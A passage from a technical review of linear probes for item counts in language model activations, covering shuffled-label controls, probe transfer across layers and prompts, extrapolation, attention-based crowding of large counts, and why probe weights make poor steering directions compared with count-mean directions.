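Garcia's layer-2 probe at the answer position corresponds to the second row. The normal approximation predicts a mean absolute error of 0.17 and about six wrong answers on the probe's 300 test prompts. The actual error was 0.183, with twelve wrong answers (96% accuracy), so the approximation slightly underestimates the error but is roughly right.

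For Qwen2.5-32B, Ait Hou and colleagues report a correlation of 0.997 between the probe's predictions and the true counts, or an $R^2$ of about 0.994, which is slightly better than Garcia's. Yet their probe is wrong after rounding in 7.7% of cases, almost twice as often as Garcia's, because its counts run from 3 to 15 and have a variance of 14. With that variance and $R^2$, the formula gives a typical error of 0.29 and an error rate of about 8%.

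Dai and Fan's probes score between 0.94 and 0.999 on held-out counts, but their typical errors vary more widely, from 0.2 to 3.2 items. These errors grow two- to six-fold from the earliest layer probed to the last. At the best layer, the probe's rounded prediction matches the true count in 69 to 96% of cases, depending on the model, and by the last layer this accuracy has fallen by 20 to 50 percentage points. In three of the six models, the probe's accuracy at the best layer is within 7 points of the model's own accuracy on the same prompts. In the other three, the probe is 19 to 38 points more accurate than the model, and this kind of gap is what makes count probes interesting.

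The probes' errors at neighbouring counts are also strongly correlated (0.94 to 0.99), so a probe that reads too high at 30 almost certainly reads too high at 31. Dai and Fan say that an analog accumulator, a running total without exact steps, would produce this pattern. A straight line fitted to states that follow a smooth curve would produce it too.

### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A high score on held-out prompts could still come from a flaw in the procedure, such as test data leaking into the fit. The standard check is to shuffle the counts among the prompts and repeat the rest of the procedure. Garcia did this 200 times. The shuffled probes had an average $R^2$ of −0.042 and never exceeded 0.045, against 0.990 for the real counts. A slightly negative value is normal, because a probe fitted to noise does a bit worse than a constant guess. In Ait Hou and colleagues' experiments,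 the shuffled probes' predictions rounded to the right count in 6.6 to 7.6% of cases, about the 7.7% expected by chance with thirteen lengths.

A probe may beat shuffled labels without using the count. Shuffling breaks the labels' link not only with the count but also with prompt length, punctuation and everything else, so a probe that uses only length would also beat shuffled labels.

Shuffling also doesn't measure memorisation, since the shuffled label of a test prompt has nothing to do with the training set. For that purpose, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed labels that are random but consistent. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, every distinct word gets a random tag and keeps it throughout, so a probe can learn the tags for words that it meets again in the test set. They define

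$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

In one set of part-of-speech experiments, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason to prefer a ridge probe to a more flexible one.

A count study could use the same idea by giving each of the 216 conditions in Garcia's benchmark a random number, the same for all its prompts, and fitting a probe to these numbers. If this probe does well on the test prompts, part of the score on the real counts may come from recognising conditions.

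A high control score is hard to interpret, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74% on random word tags, only 20 points below its score on the real ones, even though other tests had indicated that it was the most selective of the methods compared. The paper questions the assumption that a model's representations contain nothing that helps with a random task. For example, they usually encode which word is present, so a random tag attached to each word can be partly read from them. The same would apply to random numbers attached to Garcia's conditions.

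A more restricted shuffle would better separate count from length. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem. Its probes predict whether a hidden state from a written-out chain of reasoning will let the model solve the task when patched into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among states from the same position. All 50 of its main probes still did better with the real labels than with the shuffled ones.

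The equivalent for counting is to shuffle the counts only among prompts with the same number of tokens. The shuffled counts still rise with length wherever the real ones do, so a probe that uses only length scores about as well on them as on the real counts. If a probe scores higher on the real counts, it must be using something else in the activations.

### Prompts the model answers wrongly

On prompts that a model answered wrongly, Ait Hou and colleagues' probes for the true count did better than their probes for the number the model emitted. The table shows, for each model, the share of these prompts on which each probe's rounded prediction matches its own label.

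| Model | Wrong answers (of 520) | True-count probe | Emitted-number probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 221 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 154 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 59 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 311 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 316 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 363 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 278 | 0.96 | 0.76 |

In every model, the true-count probe scores far above the roughly 0.07 obtained with shuffled labels. Its accuracy on prompts the model gets wrong is more informative than the number of prompts where the probe is right and the model is wrong, because an accurate probe paired with an inaccurate model produces many such prompts anyway. Qwen2.5-32B has 131 of them, and we would expect 142 if the probe and the model made their mistakes independently.

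The probe does somewhat worse on the prompts the model gets wrong. For Qwen2.5-32B it is right on 85% of those and on 95% of the rest. List length explains a good part of the gap, because this model fails mostly on lists of 11, 13 and 15 items, and the probe is also weaker on long lists. Using the reported accuracies at each length, I estimate that a probe whose accuracy depended on length alone would score about 89% on the model's errors and 94% on the rest, which accounts for half the difference. The other half could mean that the internal count is noisier when the model fails, but it is within the sampling error.

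The emitted-number probe's low score comes partly from its training labels. Qwen2.5-72B answers 89% of the prompts correctly, so its emitted number is usually the true count, and a probe fitted to the emitted numbers is nearly the same as one fitted to the true counts. On the 59 prompts Qwen answers incorrectly, the probe will tend to return the true count instead of the emitted number. OLMo and Llama make many more errors, and their emitted-number probes score much higher. R1-Distill doesn't fit this pattern, perhaps because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. The gap between the two probes' scores is therefore poor evidence that these models represent the true count more strongly than their own answer.

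The true-count result doesn't depend on that comparison, because a probe that only decoded the model's answer would score zero on wrongly answered prompts, where the answer and the true count always differ. So the last-layer state at the answer position contains enough information to work out the number of items, even when the model prints something else. In these seven models, on this task, the errors can't generally be due to that information failing to reach the answer position.

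But this information may be the list's length in tokens rather than a count of its items. In these lists of common words, the number of tokens appears to rise in step with the number of items. If it always does, prompts of equal length have the same count, so shuffling counts among them would change nothing. Distinguishing a count from a length would then require lists whose items take different numbers of tokens.

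## Testing the probe on other layers, prompts and counts

A count probe that does well on held-out prompts may still work only at one layer, for one kind of prompt or within one range of counts. Researchers check this with four tests that are easy to confuse. For example, fitting a new probe at layer 20 and applying the layer-3 probe at layer 20 both produce an $R^2$ for layer 20. A high $R^2$ from the new probe means that the count is readable at layer 20, while a high $R^2$ from the layer-3 probe also means that the same direction reads the count at both layers.

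| Test | Probe weights | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a probe at each layer | new each time | Garcia; Ait Hou and colleagues; Dai and Fan; Shaffy and colleagues |
| Apply one layer's probe at another | unchanged | no known result for counts |
| Apply a probe to new wording or items | unchanged | Dai and Fan; Shaffy and colleagues |
| Apply a probe to counts outside its range | unchanged | Ait Hou and colleagues; Dai and Fan |

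### Refitting at every layer

Garcia fitted a separate probe at each layer of Qwen3-8B, using the average of the vectors at the mentions of cats. The table shows some of the scores converted to typical errors, measured in items. The conversion again assumes that the easy prompts are those with one to three cats.

| Layer | $R^2$, all prompts | Typical error | $R^2$, easy prompts | Typical error |
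|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.977 | 0.58 | 0.664 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.997 | 0.21 | 0.949 | 0.18 |
| 12 | 0.995 | 0.27 | 0.931 | 0.21 |
| 24 | 0.994 | 0.29 | 0.935 | 0.21 |
| 35 | 0.992 | 0.34 | 0.910 | 0.24 |

From layer 3 to layer 35, the last layer, the probe's error grows by about 60% over all prompts but only by about a third on the easy ones. Most of the increase therefore comes from passages with 5, 8 or 12 cats, where the same calculation gives an error of about 0.2 items at layer 3 and 0.4 at layer 35.

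Small differences in $R^2$ can matter a lot for exact counting. In another experiment, Garcia wrote the probe's estimate from the answer position into the scores of the digit tokens, so that the answer depended on the probe. The answer was correct 65.6% of the time with the layer-0 probe, which has an $R^2$ of 0.960, and always correct with probes from layer 2 upwards, which reach at least 0.994. If the probe's errors were normally distributed, these two $R^2$ values would give accuracies of 67% and 99% for counts from 1 to 9.

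The best layer varies a lot between models. It is layer 3 of 24 in Pythia-410M, layer 2 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, layer 30 of 32 in Mistral-7B and layer 39 of 40 in Qwen3-14B. Garcia also names layers 13 to 17 as the best in Qwen3-14B under a different test protocol. When nearly every layer scores above 0.99, the position of the best layer is weak evidence of where the model counts.

The decline with depth is steeper in the six open models of Dai and Fan. Their rounded accuracy drops by 20 to 50 percentage points between the first probed layer and the last, although $R^2$ never falls below 0.94. The first probed layer is already about a quarter of the way through the network, for example layer 19 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B.

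The model may still keep the count in later layers despite this decline. Dai and Fan also fitted classifiers for the last digit of the count, which is 7 for both 27 and 37. At the earliest probed layers, the classifiers often confuse neighbouring digits, as they would if the state encoded a smooth magnitude. In the second half of the network, they are right 33 to 42% of the time in the two gpt-oss models and 61 to 85% in three of the others, compared with an upper limit of 15 to 22% with shuffled labels. So the digit becomes easier to read in the same layers where the ridge probe gets worse. A gradual change from a magnitude code to a digit code would produce both trends.

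Garcia's results for Qwen3-8B suggest the same conclusion. A nine-class logistic classifier is right on every test prompt at the last layer but on only 47.8% at layer 2, where the ridge probe rounds to the right count 96% of the time. (The comparison is only suggestive, since a penalty that suits the last layer could be too strong for small activations at layer 2.) A ridge profile therefore measures how closely the count follows a straight line at each layer, which is narrower than measuring how much information the layer contains about the count.

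### Moving a probe between layers

There seems to be no published result for a count probe that keeps its weights and moves to another layer. Because each block adds its output to the residual stream, it is at least possible to write down what such a test would measure. If $h_3$ and $h_{20}$ are the states after layers 3 and 20, then

$$w \cdot h_{20} + b \;=\; (w \cdot h_3 + b) \;+\; \sum_{\ell=4}^{20} w \cdot (a_\ell + m_\ell)$$

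Later blocks add to the layer-3 estimate along $w$, and the effect on the probe depends on how these additions vary between prompts. If they add 4 on every prompt, the probe returns 11 for a seven-item list. For counts from 1 to 9, its $R^2$ falls to $1 - 16/6.67 = -1.4$, although it still ranks every list correctly and refitting the constant would remove the error. If the blocks add anything from −2 to +2 depending on the words in the list, no single constant can remove the error. A fair test would therefore keep the direction but refit the constant and the overall scale.

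Even this test could fail while the early count signal remains intact. Shaffy and colleagues' most accurate probe has a weight vector with a norm of 2,341, so a later block that adds only 0.0005 along the probe direction changes the estimate by 1.2 items.

Some indirect evidence indicates that the direction changes with depth. Dai and Fan compared the directions along which the average state varies with the count to the output rows of the answer tokens. Over the last quarter of the network, the cosines rise from 0.05–0.49 to 0.14–0.72. This suggests that late blocks write the count in a new form that is better aligned with the output matrix. It doesn't show whether the earlier form is still readable in those blocks.

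### New wording and new items

Of the tests on new prompts, the one by Shaffy and colleagues described earlier changed the prompts the least. It changed only the letter pair and the instruction, and kept the same task and 256-letter row.

Dai and Fan changed the task from rows of identical items to mixed rows, and the probe failed. It is still unclear whether the probe had been tracking length or the count had moved to another direction. Plotting the old probe's output against the number of targets $k$ and the length $L$ would help to separate these explanations. If the probe tracks length, its output should rise with $L$ and stay flat in $k$. If the count and the length are both now encoded in other directions, the output should be flat in both $k$ and $L$.

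The most useful test for word lists would apply the probe fitted on common words, without refitting, to the other kinds of list. This could show whether the probe tracks the number of items or the number of tokens, which always rise together in the common-word lists. Ait Hou and colleagues include this test for Qwen2.5-32B in their methods section but give no figure for it in their probe results.

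Short lists of random strings would show most clearly whether the probe counts items or tokens. Three random strings take about 13 tokens in this benchmark, roughly as many as 13 common words, so a probe that counts items should return 3 and one that counts tokens should return about 13. Eleven random strings take 49 tokens, far more than any list used to fit the probe, so the output of a probe that counts tokens may be unpredictable.

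Lists with a two-word item such as "new york" would give a finer test, because they contain one more word than items. Ait Hou and colleagues used such lists to study the model's answers but didn't report the probe's predictions for them. At even item counts, Qwen2.5-32B gave the number of items in about 65 to 78% of cases and the number of words in at most 12.5%. At odd counts it mostly gave even numbers. With 11 items it answered "12", which is also the number of words, in 85% of cases.

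### Comparing directions instead of predictions

Garcia compared the weights of two probes, one fitted on 400 natural-language counting prompts and the other on 400 synthetic ones, all in chat format. The absolute cosine between their directions was 0.114, an angle of about 83 degrees. Garcia concludes that the model encodes counts in a separate subspace for each kind of prompt.

The cosine of 0.114 between the probes is small but far above chance, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically give about 0.012. It is hard to say how high the cosine should be if the model encodes the count the same way in both cases. Each fit has ten times as many coordinates as prompts, so even two probes fitted to separate halves of the synthetic set might not agree closely. The cosine between those two probes would be the natural baseline.

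A more basic problem is that a ridge probe's weights depend on the noise as well as on the count. Without a penalty, and with enough prompts, the weights are

$$w = \mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(h, y)$$

The second factor describes how the state changes with the count. The first factor gives less weight to directions that also vary for other reasons, and those reasons differ between a story about a park and a bare list.

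Probes trained on natural and synthetic prompts can have a low cosine even if the model encodes the count identically in both formats. For example, a model could write the count equally into two coordinates, A and B. In natural prompts, the noise has a standard deviation of 2 in A and 0.2 in B, and in synthetic prompts the two are swapped. The best probe puts about 99% of its weight on the less noisy coordinate, so the natural probe has weights of roughly (0.01, 0.99) and the synthetic probe (0.99, 0.01). The cosine between them is 0.02.

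If we apply the synthetic probe to the natural prompts, its $R^2$ drops from 0.99 to 0.41 for counts from 1 to 9, because it relies on the noisy coordinate. But its predictions still rise by one per added item on average, and they wouldn't rise at all if the natural prompts used entirely different coordinates. The slope is therefore better evidence about a shared code than the cosine and the $R^2$, which on their own would probably lead a researcher to conclude that the codes are separate. Measuring the slope requires applying the probe to the other format.

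Garcia supports the claim that the two formats use separate codes with a failed transfer. Garcia retrained the digit rows of the output matrix on natural prompts and tested them on synthetic ones, where accuracy was 18.0%, compared with 20.7% without retraining. This shows that the repair is specific to a format, but the experiment didn't test how well the probe trained on natural prompts would read synthetic ones.

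The natural-language set also includes three categories of counted things that Garcia kept out of training. Accuracy on these categories was 65.2%, but that figure is again for retrained digit rows. The probe's rounded accuracy was 96.3% over 540 natural prompts, and the main results don't include a separate figure for the new categories.

### Counts outside the fitted range

Leaving one count out of the fit, as in the earlier check on lists of 11 to 14 items, tests interpolation, because the probe is still fitted on lists with smaller and larger counts. Ait Hou and colleagues also tested extrapolation on Qwen2.5-32B by fitting a probe on the 320 common-word lists with 3 to 10 items and applying it to the 200 lists with 11 to 15.

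The probe's average prediction was about 9.9 for every new length, and after rounding it never returned the right count. This happened at all four layers they show, from layer 4 to the last layer, 63. They conclude that the state doesn't contain a single count direction that continues indefinitely.

If every count had its own unrelated direction, a probe fitted on counts 3 to 10 would return their average, 6.5, for any new count. It returned 9.9 for longer lists, so their states must still be close to the state for 10 items along the probe's direction.

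A simple encoding would explain why the same model passes the interpolation test and fails this one. Suppose the state has one coordinate per number, and a list of $n$ items sets the first $n$ coordinates to 1 and the rest to 0. Coordinates 11 to 15 are 0 in every list of up to 10 items, so a probe fitted on those lists gives them no weight and returns 10 for every longer list.

Suppose we now fit the probe on all lengths from 3 to 15 except 11. Coordinates 11 and 12 are then always both 0 or both 1, and together they must raise the prediction from 10 to 12. The ridge penalty is lower when they have equal weights, because $1^2 + 1^2$ is less than $2^2 + 0^2$. An 11-item list switches on only the first of the two, so the probe returns 11. There is no evidence that Qwen2.5-32B uses this exact code, but the example shows that a model can represent large counts accurately while a probe fitted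 on small ones misses them.

Qwen2.5-32B answered 75% of the 12-item lists and 85% of the 14-item lists correctly, while the extrapolated probe got none of them right. The probe's plateau therefore doesn't mark the point where the model stops counting correctly.

This matters for a similar experiment in which Dai and Fan fitted probes on the lengths that each model counts reliably, then applied them to lengths beyond its counting capacity. A perfect probe's prediction would keep rising by one per item. Between 1.0 and 1.2 times the capacity, the prediction at the first probed layer rises by only 0.32 to 0.51 per item in five models and by 0.06 in the sixth, gpt-oss-20b. At the last layer, it falls in all six models, by 0.33 to 1.69 per item. At the two middle layers, the slopes are small and positive in three models, and at least one is negative in each of the other three.

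For a model with a capacity of 50, a slope of 0.4 means the prediction rises by 4 when the number of items goes from 50 to 60, and a slope of −1 means it falls by 10. Past the capacity, the probe gives the exact count in at most 11% of cases at any layer, which is worse than the models' own remaining accuracy. Dai and Fan interpret this as a collapse in which the early layers keep a rough magnitude but the rest of the network fails to convert it into the right number.

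The model also fails on the counts that are new to the probe, so some of the flattening could come from extrapolation alone, as it apparently did in Qwen2.5-32B. A control would be to fit the probe on the lower half of the reliable range and test it on the upper half, where the model still answers correctly. If the slope drops there too, the drop isn't a sign of collapse.

### Why large counts crowd together

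Softmax attention gives another reason for the slope to drop. An attention head takes a weighted average of the vectors it attends to, and an average doesn't grow with the number of things in it. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (2024) proves that in the extreme case, without positional encodings or causal masking, a transformer gives the sequences "10" and "1100" identical representations, because both are half ones.

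Adding one token that appears exactly once makes the count recoverable. In the one-layer model of Shaffy and colleagues, this token is a marker at the end of the sequence. If $\gamma$ is the attention weight on the marker relative to the weight on one item, then for a row that contains only items the head outputs

$$h(n) = \frac{n\, v_{\text{item}} + \gamma\, v_{\text{end}}}{n + \gamma}$$

where $v_{\text{item}}$ and $v_{\text{end}}$ are the vectors of an item and the marker. As $n$ grows, the state moves along a straight segment from $v_{\text{end}}$ towards $v_{\text{item}}$, and the fraction of the way it has covered is $n/(n+\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 10$, a second item and a twenty-first item move it by

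$$\frac{2}{12} - \frac{1}{11} \approx 0.0758 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{21}{31} - \frac{20}{30} \approx 0.0108$$

So the step from 20 to 21 is about a seventh as long as the step from 1 to 2. The segment has a fixed length, so all larger counts have to fit into the rest of it.

Other attention patterns can put the counts even closer together. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) analyses a construction in which the last token attends almost only to copies of itself. If there are $c$ copies, each gets a weight of about $1/c$, and the network has to recover $c$ from that weight. The gap between the weights for 1 and 2 copies ($1/1$ and $1/2$) is 210 times the gap between those for 20 and 21 copies ($1/20$ and $1/21$).

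A larger $\gamma$ makes the steps more even. With $\gamma = 10{,}000$, the steps between counts up to 100 differ by about 2%. But each step is then about 0.0001 of the segment, so a probe has to magnify it ten-thousandfold. Shaffy and colleagues prove that this trade-off is unavoidable in their model. For a linear readout to get every count up to $L$ right after rounding, $\gamma$ has to grow roughly with $L^2$. If attention added up the item vectors without dividing by the total weight, all the steps would be equal and there would be no trade-off.

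Layer normalisation after the attention step rescales every state to the same length, so the path becomes an arc and the angle represents the count. The steps still shrink, but more slowly at first. When the items together contribute a tenth as much as the marker, the softmax divisor has grown by 10% but the normalisation divisor by only 0.5%. This result is for one attention head without a residual connection, so it doesn't directly describe the much deeper models that researchers probe.

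Still, the formula shows how crowding affects a linear probe. With $\gamma = 10$, a straight line fitted to predict $n$ from $n/(n+10)$ for counts from 1 to 20 explains 93% of the variance. If we extend the line from 20 to 24 items, 1.2 times the fitted range, its prediction rises by about 0.33 per item. That is close to the lower end of what Dai and Fan measured at the first probed layer, even though the formula still gives each count a different value.

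The match is weak evidence for the formula, because the value of 10 is arbitrary and the probes of Dai and Fan fit better within their range than this line does. Their better fit suggests that the real path is straighter or that the probes combine several heads. The formula also can't explain the negative slopes at the last layer. Since $n/(n+\gamma)$ always increases, a line fitted to it can flatten but never slope downwards. A curved path or a real change in how the model represents the count could explain the negative slopes.

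Measurements confirm that large counts lie closer together. In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra averaged the states for each count in two models with about 30 billion parameters. Neighbouring averages were three to six times closer together at high counts than at low counts. The count was still linearly recoverable when the models answered wrongly. The large-count states were also spread over more dimensions and less stable near the output, which the simple segment doesn't predict.

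The crowding that Shaffy and colleagues measured in Qwen3-4B is milder, at a factor of about 2.2. In their prompts each added E replaces an F, so $\gamma$ isn't constant. If a head weighted all letters equally, the steps would be even. A head that gave each E about 2.4 times the weight of an F would produce the observed ratio. Unequal weighting can't be the whole explanation, though, because the crowding builds up over many layers.

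Crowding hurts a probe more when prompts with the same count scatter more widely around their average. In the example with $\gamma = 10$, suppose they scatter with a standard deviation of 0.005 of the segment. That is only 0.07 of the step between 1 and 2 items, so rounding almost never gives the wrong count. But it is almost half of the step between 20 and 21, where even a readout that corrected for the uneven spacing would be wrong about 28% of the time. If the scatter shrank along with the steps, crowding would not make the probe less accurate.

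For Qwen2.5-32B, the probe of Ait Hou and colleagues is right on 95 to 100% of lists at each length from 3 to 9 items, and on 75 to 93% at each length from 10 to 15. Crowding predicts this drop, but accuracy is lowest at 12 items and back up to 93% at 15. With 40 lists per length, sampling error could account for some of this unevenness.

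## Turning probe weights into an edit

A probe's weight vector has one entry for each coordinate of the residual stream, so a researcher can add it to the state as well as take its dot product with the state. The answer after such an edit shows whether the model depends on the count at that layer and position, but only if the edit changes the state roughly as a different number of items would, which a high probe score doesn't guarantee.

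### Adding, clamping and stepping between averages

The simplest edit adds a fixed vector $v$, multiplied by a dose $\alpha$, while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The remaining layers then compute their output from $h'$. If $v$ is the unit-length probe direction $w/\|w\|$, the edit raises the probe's output by $\alpha\|w\|$, so setting $\alpha = 1/\|w\|$ raises the probe's predicted count by one.

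Adding a vector shifts every prompt by the same amount. A clamp instead moves each state just far enough for the probe to return a target $t$:

$$h' = h + (t - w \cdot h - b)\,\frac{w}{\|w\|^2}$$

If the probe returns 3.02 for the apple prompt, a clamp to 5 adds $1.98\,w/\|w\|^2$. This is the shortest edit that makes the probe return 5, because it has no component perpendicular to $w$.

A count-mean step doesn't need a probe. The researcher averages the states at each count $n$ to get $\mu_n$, and then uses either the difference between two averages or a multiple of the average change per added item, $d$:

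$$h' = h + \mu_t - \mu_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad h' = h + (t-n)\,d$$

Dai and Fan use both clamps and multiples of the average step. Ait Hou and colleagues include steering with class means in their experiments on Qwen2.5-32B.

After a clamp, the probe's output is no evidence of an effect. Substituting $h'$ into the probe gives

$$w \cdot h' + b = w \cdot h + (t - w \cdot h - b) + b = t$$

whatever the rest of the network does. Gao and colleagues report a steering success rate of 100% on four datasets, where success means that the probe's probability for a concept ends up above 0.9999 or below 0.0001, as requested. They calculate the dose from the probe's own formula, so the 100% mainly confirms the arithmetic. In one of their examples, steering a neutral sentence towards hate speech produced "Understanding diverse perspectives fosters a richer and more inclusive society."

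They also had a language model rate steered movie reviews, without labels showing which method had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the strength of the requested sentiment rose from 1.74 to 2.88. The text did change, but much less than the probe's output suggests.

Clamping the probe to the true count also can't repair most miscounts, because the probe usually returns the true count already, as Ait Hou and colleagues found. If a model prints "6" for seven items while the probe returns 7.1, clamping to 7 lowers the probe's reading by 0.1, even though the model's answer is already too low. A steering test therefore has to clamp the probe to a number other than the true count and check whether the model's answer changes to match.

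### Why a good predictor can be a poor edit

Let $c$ be the count, $V$ its variance, $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the states, and $s = \mathrm{Cov}(h, c)$ the covariance of each coordinate with the count. The ridge solution is then

$$w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} s$$

where $\lambda$ is the earlier penalty divided by the number of prompts. Dividing $s$ by $V$ gives the least-squares estimate of how much the state changes per added item, so $s$ points in the count-mean direction. The inverse matrix, which suppresses noise, turns $w$ away from $s$.

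An example with two coordinates shows how much this matters for steering. Suppose that

$$h = (c + n,\; n)$$

where $n$ is noise with variance $q$ that differs between prompts and has nothing to do with the count. An extra item changes only the first coordinate, so $s = (V, 0)$. The matrix to invert and the resulting probe direction are

$$\Sigma + \lambda I = \begin{pmatrix} V+q+\lambda & q \\ q & q+\lambda \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w \propto (q+\lambda,\; -q)$$

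With no penalty, $w = (1, -1)$ and the probe computes $(c + n) - n = c$, the exact count. The second coordinate contains no information about the count, and it gets a weight of −1 only because subtracting it cancels the noise.

Now suppose a later layer reads the sum $h_1 + h_2 = c + 2n$, which rises by one per item on average. Moving the state along the probe's direction, $(1, -1)$, raises the first coordinate as much as it lowers the second, so the sum stays the same. Steering with this perfect probe therefore has no effect on that layer.

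The clamp fails here because it changes the noise as well as the count. To raise the probe's output by $\Delta$, it adds $(\Delta/2, -\Delta/2)$, which gives

$$\left(c + n + \tfrac{\Delta}{2},\; n - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}\right) = \left((c+\Delta) + n',\; n'\right), \qquad n' = n - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}$$

This is the state of a prompt with $\Delta$ more items and noise lower by $\Delta/2$, so $c + 2n$ does not change. If $q = 1$, clamping to five more items also lowers the noise by 2.5 standard deviations, so the later layers receive a state that real prompts would rarely produce. A count-mean step instead adds $(\Delta, 0)$, which gives the state of the same prompt with $\Delta$ more items and raises $c + 2n$ by $\Delta$.

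A larger penalty turns the probe direction towards the count-mean direction. The table uses counts from 1 to 9 and $q = 1$. Its $R^2$ values are for the best rescaled readout along each direction, so they don't reflect the shrinkage of the probe's output.

| Direction | Points along | $R^2$ as a predictor | Change in $h_1 + h_2$ for an edit of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, $\lambda = 0$ | (1, −1) | 1.00 | 0 |
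| Probe, $\lambda = q$ | (2, −1) | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Probe, $\lambda = 10q$ | (11, −1) | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Count mean | (1, 0) | 0.87 | 1.00 |

For this reader, the better a direction predicts the count, the less effect it has as an edit, so choosing $\lambda$ by held-out accuracy would select the direction that has no effect.

The count-mean direction has a more general advantage. If a later layer reads any weighted sum $r \cdot h$, then

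$$r \cdot s = \mathrm{Cov}(r \cdot h,\, c)$$

so every linear reader whose output rises with the count also responds in the right direction to a step along $s$. The probe direction comes with no such guarantee. The reader $h_1 + 2h_2$ also rises by one per item, yet it falls when the state moves along $(1, -1)$.

The probe direction can still be the better choice for some models. If a later layer computes $h_1 - h_2$, it cancels the noise just as the probe does, and an edit of length 1 changes its output by 1.41 along the probe direction but only by 1 along the count mean. Training a model to count accurately would tend to favour such a layer. Whether $w$ or $s$ steers better therefore depends on how the later layers use $h_1$ and $h_2$, which we can't determine from the probing data alone.

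The later layers may also not use $s$, for example because the count at the answer position is only a by-product. Then $r \cdot s = 0$ for every later reader, and no step along $s$ will change the answer. Even if an edit along $s$ does change the answer, it could do so by changing the apparent length of the prompt rather than the count, because the average difference between seven-item and five-item lists includes the extra tokens and commas.

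### Filters and patterns

Haufe and colleagues (2014) described the same problem in brain imaging, where researchers had interpreted decoder weights as maps of where a signal was. They distinguished a filter, which extracts a signal from noisy measurements, from a pattern, which describes how the signal appears in those measurements. In the example, $(1, -1)$ is the filter and $(1, 0)$ is the pattern.

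Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix recovers the pattern. This is exact without a penalty, since $\Sigma w = s$, and approximate but often close with one. In the example with $\lambda = q$, the probe direction $(2, -1)$ becomes $(2V + q,\, q)$, or about $(14.3, 1)$, which is within 4 degrees of the count mean. A researcher who has kept the activations can convert an existing probe into a steering direction without fitting anything new.

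Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, apply this distinction to sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a small number of active features. The encoder weights detect a feature, and the decoder weights describe what the feature adds to the activations. Citing Haufe and colleagues, Jørgensen and Hansen treat the decoder weights as the feature's representation. They measure a feature's strength with the encoder and change it by adding a multiple of the decoder vector to the activations.

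The same division of labour is possible for counts. The probe measures how far the state is from the target, and the count-mean direction supplies the change:

$$h' = h + (t - w \cdot h - b)\,\frac{d}{w \cdot d}$$

The probe again returns exactly $t$. In the two-coordinate example, the result is $(t + n,\, n)$, the state the same prompt would have had with $t$ items. The divisor $w \cdot d$ is the average rise in the probe's output per real item. Without the ridge penalty, $w \cdot d$ equals the probe's $R^2$, so it is close to 1 for a good probe.

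Raising the ridge penalty until $w$ points along $s$ is less practical. The penalty has to be large compared with the variance in every direction that matters, and such a probe predicts little more than the average count unless someone rescales its output. The penalties used for actual count probes can be far weaker. Shaffy and colleagues' procedure selected one that leaves the noise-cancelling weights almost intact.

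Standardising the coordinates also changes the limit under a strong penalty. When converted back to the original coordinates, each weight is proportional to the matching entry of $s$ divided by that coordinate's variance, so coordinates that vary a lot still get less weight than they have in the count mean.

### Evidence on choosing a direction

The largest comparison of steering directions concerns topics rather than counts. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) steered two Gemma 2 models towards concepts such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They used 500 concepts at each of four model layers and fitted directions from 144 labelled examples per concept. Among other methods, they tested the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and the weights of a logistic probe. They applied both with the same additive edit.

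A language model scored each steered text from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The final score was the harmonic mean of the three, so a text that scored zero for fluency scored zero overall, however often it mentioned the concept. Of the methods that edit activations along a learned direction, only one came close to prompting or fine-tuning, and Wu and colleagues had trained its direction partly on the steered text itself. The probe and the mean difference had no such training and were not competitive, though the mean difference beat sparse autoencoders.

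Mean differences were also among the best detectors in *AxBench*, which seems to contradict the example above, where the filter predicts better. The likely reason is that a filter can only cancel noise that appears in the training examples, and 144 examples give little information about the noise in thousands of coordinates. However, Gao and colleagues found that tuned ridge probes beat mean differences by about 4 percentage points at the best layer.

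Rankings like these also depend on how strongly the edit is applied. On the same benchmark, Jørgensen and Hansen used labelled data to select autoencoder features and chose a separate strength for each one. Their scores came close to those of a standard fine-tuning method, although prompting still did better.

Gao and colleagues tested the stability of each type of direction by recomputing it twenty times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the training data. In the median setting, the cosine between two of the resulting directions, averaged over the layers, was 0.99 for mean differences, 0.90 for tuned ridge probes and 0.81 for probes with a fixed penalty. The derivation would predict this order, because estimating an average takes less data than estimating a noise-cancelling filter.

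But a more stable direction doesn't necessarily steer better. In the judged test with movie reviews, Gao and colleagues compared their ridge direction with one from a method that averages over many probes. The averaged directions were more stable, at 0.95, but raised the sentiment score only to 2.14, compared with 2.88 for ridge. The comparison covers only one concept and 160 texts, so it can't show which method is better in general.

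Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) compare ridge with ordinary regression in *Molecules Meet Language*. They trained a transformer to compress a molecule's text description into a vector of 256 numbers and then reconstruct the description. They moved this vector along a probe's weights, decoded it into a new molecule and calculated the probed property from that molecule, so the result doesn't depend on the probe's own output.

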